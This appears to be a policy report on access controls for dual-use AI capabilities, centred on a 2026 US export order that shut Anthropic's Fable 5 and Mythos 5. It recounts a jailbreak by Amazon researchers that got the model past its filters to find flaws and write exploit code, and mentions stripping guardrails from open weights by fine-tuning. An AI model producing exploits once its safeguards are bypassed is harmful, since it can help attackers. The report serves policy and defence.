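# When AI companies cannot tell users apart: coarse access controls and the release of dangerous capabilities

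## Background: what a developer can know about its users

Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell access to large AI models over the internet. Customers send requests to a model running on the company's computers and receive its answers. Some capabilities of the strongest models are dual use, which means that they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A developer would like to offer such a capability only to people who will use it well, and how close it comes to that depends on what it can find out about its users. If it can find out very little, it can only offer the capability to everyone or to no one.

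Finding flaws in software is the standard example, because both a company repairing its product and a criminal trying to break in have to find the flaw first. Security staff also write exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw, to check that the flaw is real and that the repair works. The news site Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* that one of Anthropic's models took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. An administrator can use such a program to find machines that still lack the repair, and a thief can use it to break into them.

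The biology example concerns adeno-associated viruses, whose shells carry some gene therapies into patients' cells. Anthropic used unpublished candidates from Dyno Therapeutics to test whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the shell's assembly. Without any training for the task, the models did better than specialised protein models. This skill helps people design therapies, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. It is less clear how much it would help, since Anthropic says shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

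### From internal use to open weights

A developer with such a model has roughly five ways to release it. It can keep the model for internal use. It can give access only to a named list of outside organisations. It can run tiered access, in which different groups get different levels of capability at the same time; this is called a trusted access programme when vetted users get capabilities that the developer blocks for the public. It can open the model to everyone but use a content filter, usually a smaller AI model called a safety classifier, to read requests and answers and block some of them. Or it can publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. In a staged release, the developer gives the model to larger and larger groups over time, moving from the more restricted of these options towards the more open ones.

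In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model it had built in four sizes. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) recounts that OpenAI therefore published the smallest version immediately and the other three over the next nine months. Four research institutions got early access, under a legal agreement or through a controlled interface. OpenAI watched public forums and found some discussion of misuse but almost no sign of anyone acting on it, though it acknowledged that it could not see what states were doing. It hoped the staged release would serve as a test case for later developers. The release did very little to distinguish between users, since everyone except the four partners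 got each version's weights at the same time.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed that developers let people use a model in limited ways without giving them the model file. The early example was GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, which OpenAI ran on its own servers for approved users. Shevlane did not count GPT-2 because its smaller versions were worse at nearly everything, including harmless tasks, and because nothing prevented people from modifying them. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman treated gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with several of these levels.

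Open weights are the extreme case, because a developer cannot refuse anyone who has already downloaded the file. Users' requests never reach its servers, so it has no accounts to close and no logs to read. Shevlane adds that a developer cannot take back what it has shared, and that recipients can pass it on. Asking people to register before they download helps only a little. Solaiman calls gating unreliable for downloadable models and cites the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose weights leaked in 2022, 12 days after its maker first offered it as a hosted service. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that anyone who holds the weights can easily remove current safeguards by fine-tuning, a short round of further training. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, cites a community version of a model published by OpenAI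 that had most of its guardrails removed. The largest models still need more computing power than most people own, which remains a barrier to using them after download.

### Fable and Mythos

A developer that keeps the model file to itself can still sort its users. Anthropic does this by offering one model under two names. Claude Fable is the public version, with filters on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards, for users whom Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a named list of organisations in April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. The current versions, as of December 2026, are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now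 cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had a similar two-tier system by June.

Since the underlying model is the same, a difference in scores between the two comes from the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable. In offensive security work the gap is of another order: when Anthropic ran Fable 5 on such tasks with the filters set to block, it made no progress on them. (Those tests did not include attempts to evade the filters.)

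### What a hosted service can find out

Anyone deciding who gets the less restricted version has to work from signals like these.

| Signal | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One login sent these requests, so the developer can read them together and close the login | Who is typing, and how many people share the login |
| Payment card | Someone has the use of a card, usually with a billing country | Whether the card belongs to the user |
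| Internet address | Roughly where the connection comes from | Where the user is, since a relay service can substitute its own address |
| Phone number | The user can receive a code at that number | Who the user is; people rent and borrow numbers |
| Identity document with selfie | The face at the camera matches a document that a government issued | What the person intends, and who uses the account afterwards |
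| Employer's email domain | The user controls a mailbox at that organisation | The user's job there, and whether the employer knows about the work |
| Business registration | A legal entity exists under that name | What the entity does, and who stands behind it |
| Nationality | Which state counts the person as a citizen | Where the person lives and for whom they work |
| Stated purpose | What the applicant is willing to put in writing | Whether it is true |

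An identity document is the strongest of these forms of evidence that a service can request from a stranger. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* requires a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, excludes photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges, and states that users may also have to take a live selfie. Even when the document is genuine and belongs to the person presenting it, the check doesn't reveal their intentions, so someone who plans to cause harm can still pass.

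Identity verification mainly helps developers attach consequences to misuse. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, puts the cost of commercial identity checks at under $2 per user and expects them to serve mainly as a deterrent before an incident and an audit trail after one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which argues that verified virologists could have access to dual-use capabilities, points out that bans are harder to evade when accounts are verified, because a banned user has to pass the identity check again instead of opening another anonymous account in minutes.

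A developer can check a user's identity without learning their nationality. A driving licence, for example, satisfies Anthropic's check but usually does not show citizenship. When a company applies, only the person who fills in the form has to show a document, not the colleagues who will use the model. A developer can therefore verify all its business customers and still not know which of the people using its model are foreign nationals.

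Developers can learn more about their users by combining signals. Anthropic asks organisations applying to its *Cyber Verification Program*, through which security professionals obtain Mythos, for a legal name, address and registration number, an account on the organisation's own email domain where it has one, the applicant's identity document, and a description of the work. A small security-testing firm that wants permission for offensive work must, if it lacks better-known accreditations, have been in business registers for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates, and produce a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A patient fraudster could meet any one of these requirements, but together they exclude a company set up last week to gain access. They still describe the applicant's past, and a skilled tester with a good record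 could later misuse the model.

A developer can learn more about users' intent from their conduct, but it sees that conduct only after giving them access. Anthropic says it keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days because some attacks show up only across many requests.

### Four ways a check can be coarse

A user check is any means of granting or refusing access based on who is asking. It is coarse if it sorts by a trait only loosely related to the risk, or if it can only admit or refuse whole groups at once. A check can be coarse in any of four ways without being coarse in the others.

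A user's traits may be a poor guide to whether that user is dangerous. Country of residence is the clearest example, since nearly everyone in any country is harmless and attackers live in most countries. A professional certificate is a better guide to who needs an offensive security tool, though it shows skill and professional standing more than motive.

The unit of access is the smallest thing the check can admit or refuse. It may be a country, an organisation, a workspace inside an organisation's account, a person or a project. In the Cyber Verification Program, the unit depends on what the customer has bought. Large companies can assign access by role, and customers with programmers' accounts can assign it by workspace. On the Team plan, approval covers every user, so if a small firm is approved because it has one security specialist, its bookkeeper gets the capability too. Coarse units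 can also refuse too many people. On programmers' accounts, a customer that exceeds its quota of approved users for offensive work (75 in the middle tier) loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit.

The time a check takes matters as much. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders earlier or better access to AI than attackers get, describes a process in which users apply, pass a background check, log in securely and renew their access periodically, with the riskiest models perhaps available only from secured terminals. Each step makes the process more accurate but slower. Anthropic aims to decide on requests for defensive access in two days and for offensive testing in two weeks, though it is running behind on offensive testing and sets no target for work on systems such as power grids. A two-week check is tolerable for a planned test, but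 it doesn't help a hospital with an intruder in its network tonight, or a developer that must suddenly sort the users it already has.

Finally, a check may control access to one capability or to the whole model. The biology programme that Anthropic announced in June 2026 was fine-grained, because it would lift the biology and chemistry filters for selected researchers and leave the cybersecurity filters in place. GPT-2's staged release was coarse, because holding back the larger versions also held back their help with poetry and programming. The US order of June 2026 had an even coarser result, as Anthropic then switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including people who had never asked either model about security or biology.

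### User checks and content filters

A content filter screens what the user asks or what the model answers, so it works poorly when the same text could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Both a vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system need the answer. The conversation may contain clues to the user's purpose, but the user can falsely claim to work in a laboratory. An attacker can also break a plainly harmful request into a series of ordinary questions that each pass the filter.

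A developer that does not know its users can use a filter to block a whole topic for all of them. Anthropic did this when it launched Fable 5. It sent most requests on biology and chemistry to a fallback, the older and weaker model Claude Opus 4.8, and said that the filters would catch harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the share must have been far higher for working biologists, since the average also covers users such as programmers and lawyers. The current version has a similar design. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists Opus 4.8 as the usual fallback for flagged security requests and Opus 5 for biology.

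Conversely, if no filter can separate the defender's request from the attacker's, the developer can check the person and relax the filter. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published shortly before Fable 5 came out, said that neither the company nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release. Until it had them, Anthropic relied on limiting access to a list of admitted organisations rather than on a filter.

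Wybitul proposes combining the classification of answers with the verification of users. A classifier would sort the model's answers by category of risk, and the system would then check whether the user holds the credential required for that category. Basic biology would require no credential, gene-editing protocols would require an identity check, and viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version, which required verification for every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85% of queries. However, biosafety certificates do not exist in every country, so some honest researchers would be unable to provide one.

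Wybitul also argues that access controls can be a strict improvement if developers ask for credentials only where they would otherwise refuse, because honest users can either accept the refusal, as before, or get verified. This is true for honest users, but a blanket refusal also stops malicious ones. Replacing it with a credential check is therefore as safe only if the check keeps malicious users out, or if those it lets through would have got around the refusal anyway.

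## The US order of June 2026 that shut two models for everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5, but only a few organisations in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5. The company told Axios that it had no timeline yet for a standard programme to vet more users. On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give foreigners either model without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreigners, and that night it switched off both models for every customer.

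### From a jailbreak to a shutdown

The dispute started at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells its models through Amazon's cloud service. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

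*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reconstructed what followed from interviews with people on several sides. Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

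Officials spent hours on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the models, but accounts of what they asked for differ. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic described a call at 1 pm Eastern in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic announced its fix 18 days later, so with a 90-minute deadline, a request to fix or withdraw was in practice a request to withdraw.

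The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. By about 10 pm, users had lost access. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

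### Deemed exports

Lutnick's letter told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination in the world, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply, according to a Bloomberg article published in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers US export rules, which cover dual-use goods, software and technical information. The bureau normally changes its rules after public consultation, but it can also impose a licence requirement on one company immediately by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did on 12 June.

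An export rule can apply to people inside the United States because of a doctrine called the deemed export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil, the law treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* give the example of an Indian citizen who is a permanent resident of the United Kingdom. Showing that person controlled technology in the United States counts as exporting it to the United Kingdom. The bureau's reason for the rule is that working side by side in a laboratory or on a factory floor is the most effective way to disclose technical know-how.

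Ordinarily the company must then check whether sending the same technology to that country would need a licence, so a British engineer can see a good deal that a Chinese engineer cannot. The 12 June letter made this check irrelevant because it required a licence for every country, which put Canadians and Britons in the same position as Russians.

Press accounts conflicted over whether the order barred permanent residents (green card holders). Tech Jacks Solutions' *Reports of Identity Checks and Nationality Controls on Fable 5 Are Unconfirmed* (2026) counted them among those barred. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher at Anthropic, was exempt because he has a green card. Permanent residents were almost certainly exempt. Lutnick used the term "foreign person", and according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable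 an Export?* the letter relied on the definition in the export regulations, which excludes US citizens and lawful permanent residents. The underlying statute, which CustomsMobile reproduces, also excludes certain "protected" individuals, who according to BIS include refugees and people with asylum. Students and workers on temporary visas are foreign persons under both texts.

The confusion may have come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), which referred to "any foreign national". The public had only that wording for four days, until Bloomberg published the letter.

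### What sorting the users would have taken

Anthropic said it shut out everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could still lawfully serve only US persons (citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals) inside the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses could have roughly screened out users abroad, and Anthropic already kept its models from foreign adversaries, according to Axios. Separating US persons from foreign persons within the United States was harder, and the difficulty depended on the kind of customer.

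For an individual subscriber, Anthropic has a login, usually a payment card, and an internet address in a place such as Ohio. These details don't show whether the user is a citizen, a green-card holder or a visiting student from Brazil. A driving licence would not show this either, and a passport check would get some people wrong, because a German with a green card carries a German passport but still counts as a US person. The company would have had to collect US passports, green cards and refugee papers, match each to a face, and decide what to do about shared logins. Applying to BIS for licences would not have avoided the problem. Steptoe, a law firm, noted that Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used the models. BIS recommends that an application for a deemed export give the name and address of every foreign national on it, which is practical for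 a laboratory hiring three engineers but not for a consumer product.

Company accounts are easier to screen in one respect, because employers know more about their staff than Anthropic does. Anthropic could have asked each US customer to mark which employees were US persons and then blocked the rest. But employers who sort their staff in a hurry can break another law. The law firm WSGR describes a Justice Department complaint that accused SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees and asylum holders, whom export rules treat as US persons. An employer that decided AI access by passport could wrongly exclude the same people.

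Mixed teams also share their work. If an American engineer has Fable 5 review some code and saves its comments where a Canadian colleague reads them, the company may have made a deemed export. That depends on whether the order controlled only the model or also its answers, and lawyers could not agree on that. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that customers might have to account for internal tools, autonomous agents and any system that passes prompts to the models on a foreign employee's behalf.

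Some customers use Anthropic's programming interface (API) to build its models into their own products. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, does this with the drafting and case-management tools it sells to attorneys. Anthropic can see that a request comes from Legion's account, but not which attorney or assistant typed it. To tell these users apart, Legion would have had to check each user's status and attach the result to every request, and Anthropic would have had to trust that result. Anthropic could have demanded a contractual promise from resellers within a day or so, but this would not have verified any user's status, and Lutnick had threatened Anthropic itself with penalties.

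Cloud platforms add another layer between Anthropic and the user. A company that uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft has its account with that platform and may resell the access it buys. The platforms can switch a model off by region, but regions are defined by where the computers are. Turning off the European regions would not have cut off a French engineer using an account in Virginia. The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* called selective enforcement impractical on a service shared by so many customers and described a global shutoff as "the path of least resistance".

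### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and officials gave their reasons mostly through the press. One told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which might take a few weeks. Another official said that the administration did not regard other companies' models as threats because none reached the level of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking blamed Anthropic for dismissing the finding as isolated, and said that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House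 committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of the model spreading, according to S&P Global (2026).

Some officials may already have wanted controls before the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos. In March the Pentagon had also declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over military uses of its models, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that some observers saw the order as further punishment.

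Few of these reasons concern nationality. If a jailbreak lets people extract help with cyberattacks, an American criminal can use it as well as a foreign one, and both can attack unprotected government systems. The order used nationality because it relied on export law, which covers foreign destinations and foreign persons. Nationality was therefore a coarse criterion, and better checks by Anthropic would not have fixed that.

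Anthropic objected mainly to the evidence. It said the government had described the jailbreak to it only verbally, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. When Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed nothing specific to Mythos. It also argued that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all releases. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a process set out in statute.

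Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it gave the Amazon report to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, and she reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. The government has not published a competing analysis. When a member of Congress pressed Kessler on whether BIS had done its own, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says that the centre tested both the original and later versions of its safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

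In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out the case for acting first. The argument is that if officials believe a jailbreak might give foreign persons dangerous capabilities, the cautious course is to suspend access quickly and settle the technical merits afterwards, because a suspension can be reversed and an attack cannot. This argument is strongest if the suspension is short and does little harm, and it depends on officials having some reason to think that this model would add to what attackers could already get elsewhere.

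### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick cited two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported offensive abilities gave this worry some factual basis, but it found no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person in every country.

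The more basic difficulty is that a Claude user never receives the model. BIS had issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that under a 2016 BIS rule, merely potential access to technology is not a "release" of it. Without a release there is no deemed export, and Commerce would have had no authority over foreign nationals inside the United States.

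The essay considers the government's possible reply that access might still leak the technology through distillation. In distillation, a rival questions a model many thousands of times and trains its own model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. So the possibility of laborious extraction does not seem to be enough for the rule to apply.

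Rozenshtein was more favourable to the government, calling its authority plausible on its face. He distinguished three things that Commerce might be controlling. Export law fits the weights best, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only the company's foreign staff, perhaps including researchers it needed to repair the safeguards. Export law might also cover dangerous answers, as information necessary for making or using controlled items. A ban on all foreign access is the hardest to justify because it assumes that the filters fail to stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground".

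The choice among these theories also determined how many people Anthropic had to check. A control on weights would have required checking its own employees, whose status it presumably knew. A control on dangerous answers would have called for a content filter. Only a control on access required Anthropic to know every user's nationality.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked, among other things, whether other public models had the same capability and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 act. Kessler said in July that Commerce's letter had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers. Commerce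 withdrew the controls a week later.

### Customers without the models

Legion is an American company, but its developers include Canadians working in Canada. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a small software firm cannot recover ground it loses to competitors during a suspension. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models for danger, lost access while it was evaluating the two models.

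More than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, wrote to the administration on 14 June that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government (*Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026) that companies had limited time to fix their systems before attackers made full use of advanced AI, and that the restriction shortened that time. She expected even a ban covering only foreigners to split security teams, slow repairs and push people towards less visible workarounds.

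Losing Mythos 5 must have mattered far more for security work than losing Fable 5, whose filters already blocked most security requests. Fable 5's users mainly lost a better model for other tasks. They could fall back on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and some had had only three days to come to rely on Fable 5.

### From nationality to employer

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, to "their foreign national employees", and to its own foreign staff. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quote the passage in the same words, so there is little doubt that it covered approved organisations' foreign workers. Anthropic described the list as US organisations that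 operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained.

Access now depended on the organisation rather than the person. A Canadian engineer at a power company on the list could use Mythos 5 again, and neither the company nor Anthropic had to record the engineer's nationality. An American at a firm that was not on the list still could not use the model, despite never having needed a licence.

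A person's employer is probably a better guide to risk than their nationality, because a power company has usually interviewed its engineers, can see what they do at work and can dismiss them. Exempting whole organisations is still coarse, though, and the government was relying on each one to supervise its own people. The exemption also mentions employees but not contractors, so a foreign consultant at a listed company may still have needed a licence.

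OpenAI came under a similar arrangement without a formal order. Mayer Brown reported that on the same day another developer, evidently OpenAI, announced that it was releasing new models first to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and that it had told the government who the partners were. The company called this a "short-term step" towards wider availability within weeks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* identifies the models as the GPT-5.6 family, which OpenAI released more widely in July. It calls the preview government-mandated, a stronger term than the company used. OpenAI had said, either to Axios or publicly, that such reviews were not sustainable.

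The preview's one practical advantage over the order of 12 June was that it came before the general release, so OpenAI had no existing users to sort or cut off.

### The terms of return

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own services and soon afterwards on the cloud platforms. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations while Anthropic and the government discussed adding more.

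The dispute was over foreigners' access, but Anthropic resolved it by changing the content filter for users of every nationality rather than adding a nationality check. It trained a new classifier on the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. That figure does not show how well the filter would block a different technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the new filter would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and within days users were complaining of tighter limits on coding tasks.

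Anthropic also promised government officials early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It committed to telling the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and working towards a voluntary industry standard. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, based on how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Judging by Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

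These published promises may not be the whole agreement. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed, and that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke them.

### How much was due to weak verification

Lutnick's order barred people abroad and foreign persons in the United States from using Anthropic's two models, so they would have lost access even with a perfect identity check. US persons inside the country also lost access, although the order allowed them to use both models. Weak verification and the immediate deadline can explain only why this second group lost access.

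The deadline is enough to explain why Anthropic shut the models for everyone on the first night. Less than five hours passed between the letter's arrival and the shutdown, and no company could have collected and checked millions of documents in that time. Anthropic would have needed to have its users' immigration status on file already, and it had little reason to collect it while BIS's published opinions said that remote access was not an export.

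The deadline becomes a weaker explanation the longer the shutdown lasted. Anthropic could have left the models off by default and readmitted US persons as they proved their status, perhaps beginning with companies willing to certify their staff. It had not done so by the time the controls ended. Verification was certainly part of the difficulty, but such a check would also hardly have been worth building if the dispute was about to end, and both sides had signalled that they wanted to settle quickly. The penalties also favoured keeping everyone out, since Anthropic risked prosecution for admitting a foreigner but no legal penalty for refusing an American. (Sanctions law creates a similar incentive, because a company can owe civil penalties even if it did not know that its customer was forbidden.) Reddie also notes that the shutdown may have served a political purpose. A worldwide outage presumably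 put more pressure on the administration than a ban that affected only foreigners would have.

Mythos 5 is the more telling case because Anthropic knew its customers, a small number of organisations it had chosen and could have phoned that evening. It still cut them all off because it could not separate the foreign staff from the rest within each organisation. Once the government stopped requiring that separation, Anthropic restored access to the listed organisations within four days.

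## A simple model: when checking users beats both releasing and withholding

A developer with a dual-use capability can release it to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or check applicants and admit those who pass. Simple algebra shows when each choice is best and how good a check must be to be worth having. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

### The harm ratio

Suppose that a share m of the people who want the capability are malicious and the rest are honest. Each honest user gains a benefit b from access, and each malicious user who gets in causes an expected harm h. The harm ratio r is the expected harm from admitting everyone divided by the benefit to honest users from admitting everyone:

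r = mh / ((1 − m)b)

It is easiest to count in units of the total honest benefit. Release is then worth 1 − r and withholding is worth 0. A check has a pass rate t, the share of honest applicants it admits, and a leak rate l, the share of malicious applicants it admits. It keeps a fraction t of the benefit and lets through a fraction l of the harm, so it is worth t − lr. (An honest user who gives up halfway through the form counts as refused.)

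The check beats withholding if t − lr is above 0, which means that r is below t/l. It beats release if t − lr is above 1 − r, which rearranges to r above (1 − t)/(1 − l). If t is greater than l, and leaving cost aside, the check is therefore the best of the three options when

(1 − t)/(1 − l) < r < t/l

The people the check admits have a harm-to-benefit ratio of rl/t, and below the upper limit they do more good than harm. The people it refuses have a ratio of r(1 − l)/(1 − t), and above the lower limit they would have done more harm than good.

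A strong check that admits 90% of honest applicants and 5% of malicious ones is the best option for any r from about 0.11 to 18. A weak check that admits 60% and 30% is best only from about 0.57 to 2. If a check admits both groups at the same rate (t = l), both limits are 1, so the developer should release if r is below 1 and withhold if it is above 1. A lottery would be such a check, as would a nationality check if attackers held the same mix of passports as everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), which describes a model with separable modules for dual-use knowledge, likewise concludes that developers who cannot differentiate access face an all-or-nothing choice.

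Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) considers a doctor who can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test first. It derives two threshold probabilities of disease and shows that testing is best only between them. *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* (Mungan) adds that many tests produce a score whose cut-off the doctor can move, so treating the error rates as fixed understates the range over which testing is useful. Similarly, if the weak check rests on a score, the developer might relax it to t = 0.9 and l = 0.7, or tighten it to t = 0.2 and l = 0.04. With these two settings and the original one available, some version of the check is best for r from about 0.33 to 5.

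Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, derive the lower limit differently. They observe that nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders legitimate use, which they call the misuse-use tradeoff. To assess it, they multiply two ratios. The "value ratio" is the total harm of the misuses divided by the total value of the uses, which is r. The "targetedness ratio" rises as a measure prevents more misuses for each legitimate use it affects, and it equals (1 − l)/(1 − t) for a check that simply refuses people. The check beats release exactly when the product is above 1.

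Their formula has no upper limit, so it can't show when a leaky check is worse than withholding. They do accept that some capabilities should not exist at all, such as an app that removes people's clothes in photographs. They also expect capability restrictions to be blunt in general, because a developer has to act before anyone has done harm, while the police or a social media platform can look at what a person did.

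Checking people also costs money. If the check costs c per applicant and nearly all applicants are honest, the value of checking falls by about c/b. The range of r where checking beats both alternatives narrows from both ends and disappears once c/b reaches t − l. With a benefit of $100 per honest user, the weak check is never worth more than $30 per applicant and the strong check never more than $85, whatever r is.

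### A million users and a hundred attackers

Suppose a million people want a capability and 100 of them are malicious. Each honest user would gain $100 from it, and each malicious user would do $1.5 million of damage on average. The total benefit is about $100 million and the total harm $150 million, so r is about 1.5.

Release loses about $50 million, and withholding gains nothing. The weak check admits 600,000 honest users, who add $60 million in benefits, and 30 attackers, who cause $45 million in harm, for a net gain of $15 million. The strong check admits 900,000 honest users and five attackers, for a net gain of $82.5 million. If either check cost $2 per applicant, its gain would fall by $2 million.

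The strong check still refuses about 100,000 honest people to stop 95 attackers, or more than 1,000 for each attacker. This is worthwhile only because the harm from one attacker is 15,000 times the benefit to one honest user, so the number of refusals alone doesn't show whether the check is useful.

Changing the harm per attacker, and nothing else, gives the following results.

| Harm per attacker | r | Release | Withhold | Weak check | Strong check |
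|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 0.05 | +$95m | 0 | +$58.5m | +$89.8m |
| $300,000 | 0.3 | +$70m | 0 | +$51m | +$88.5m |
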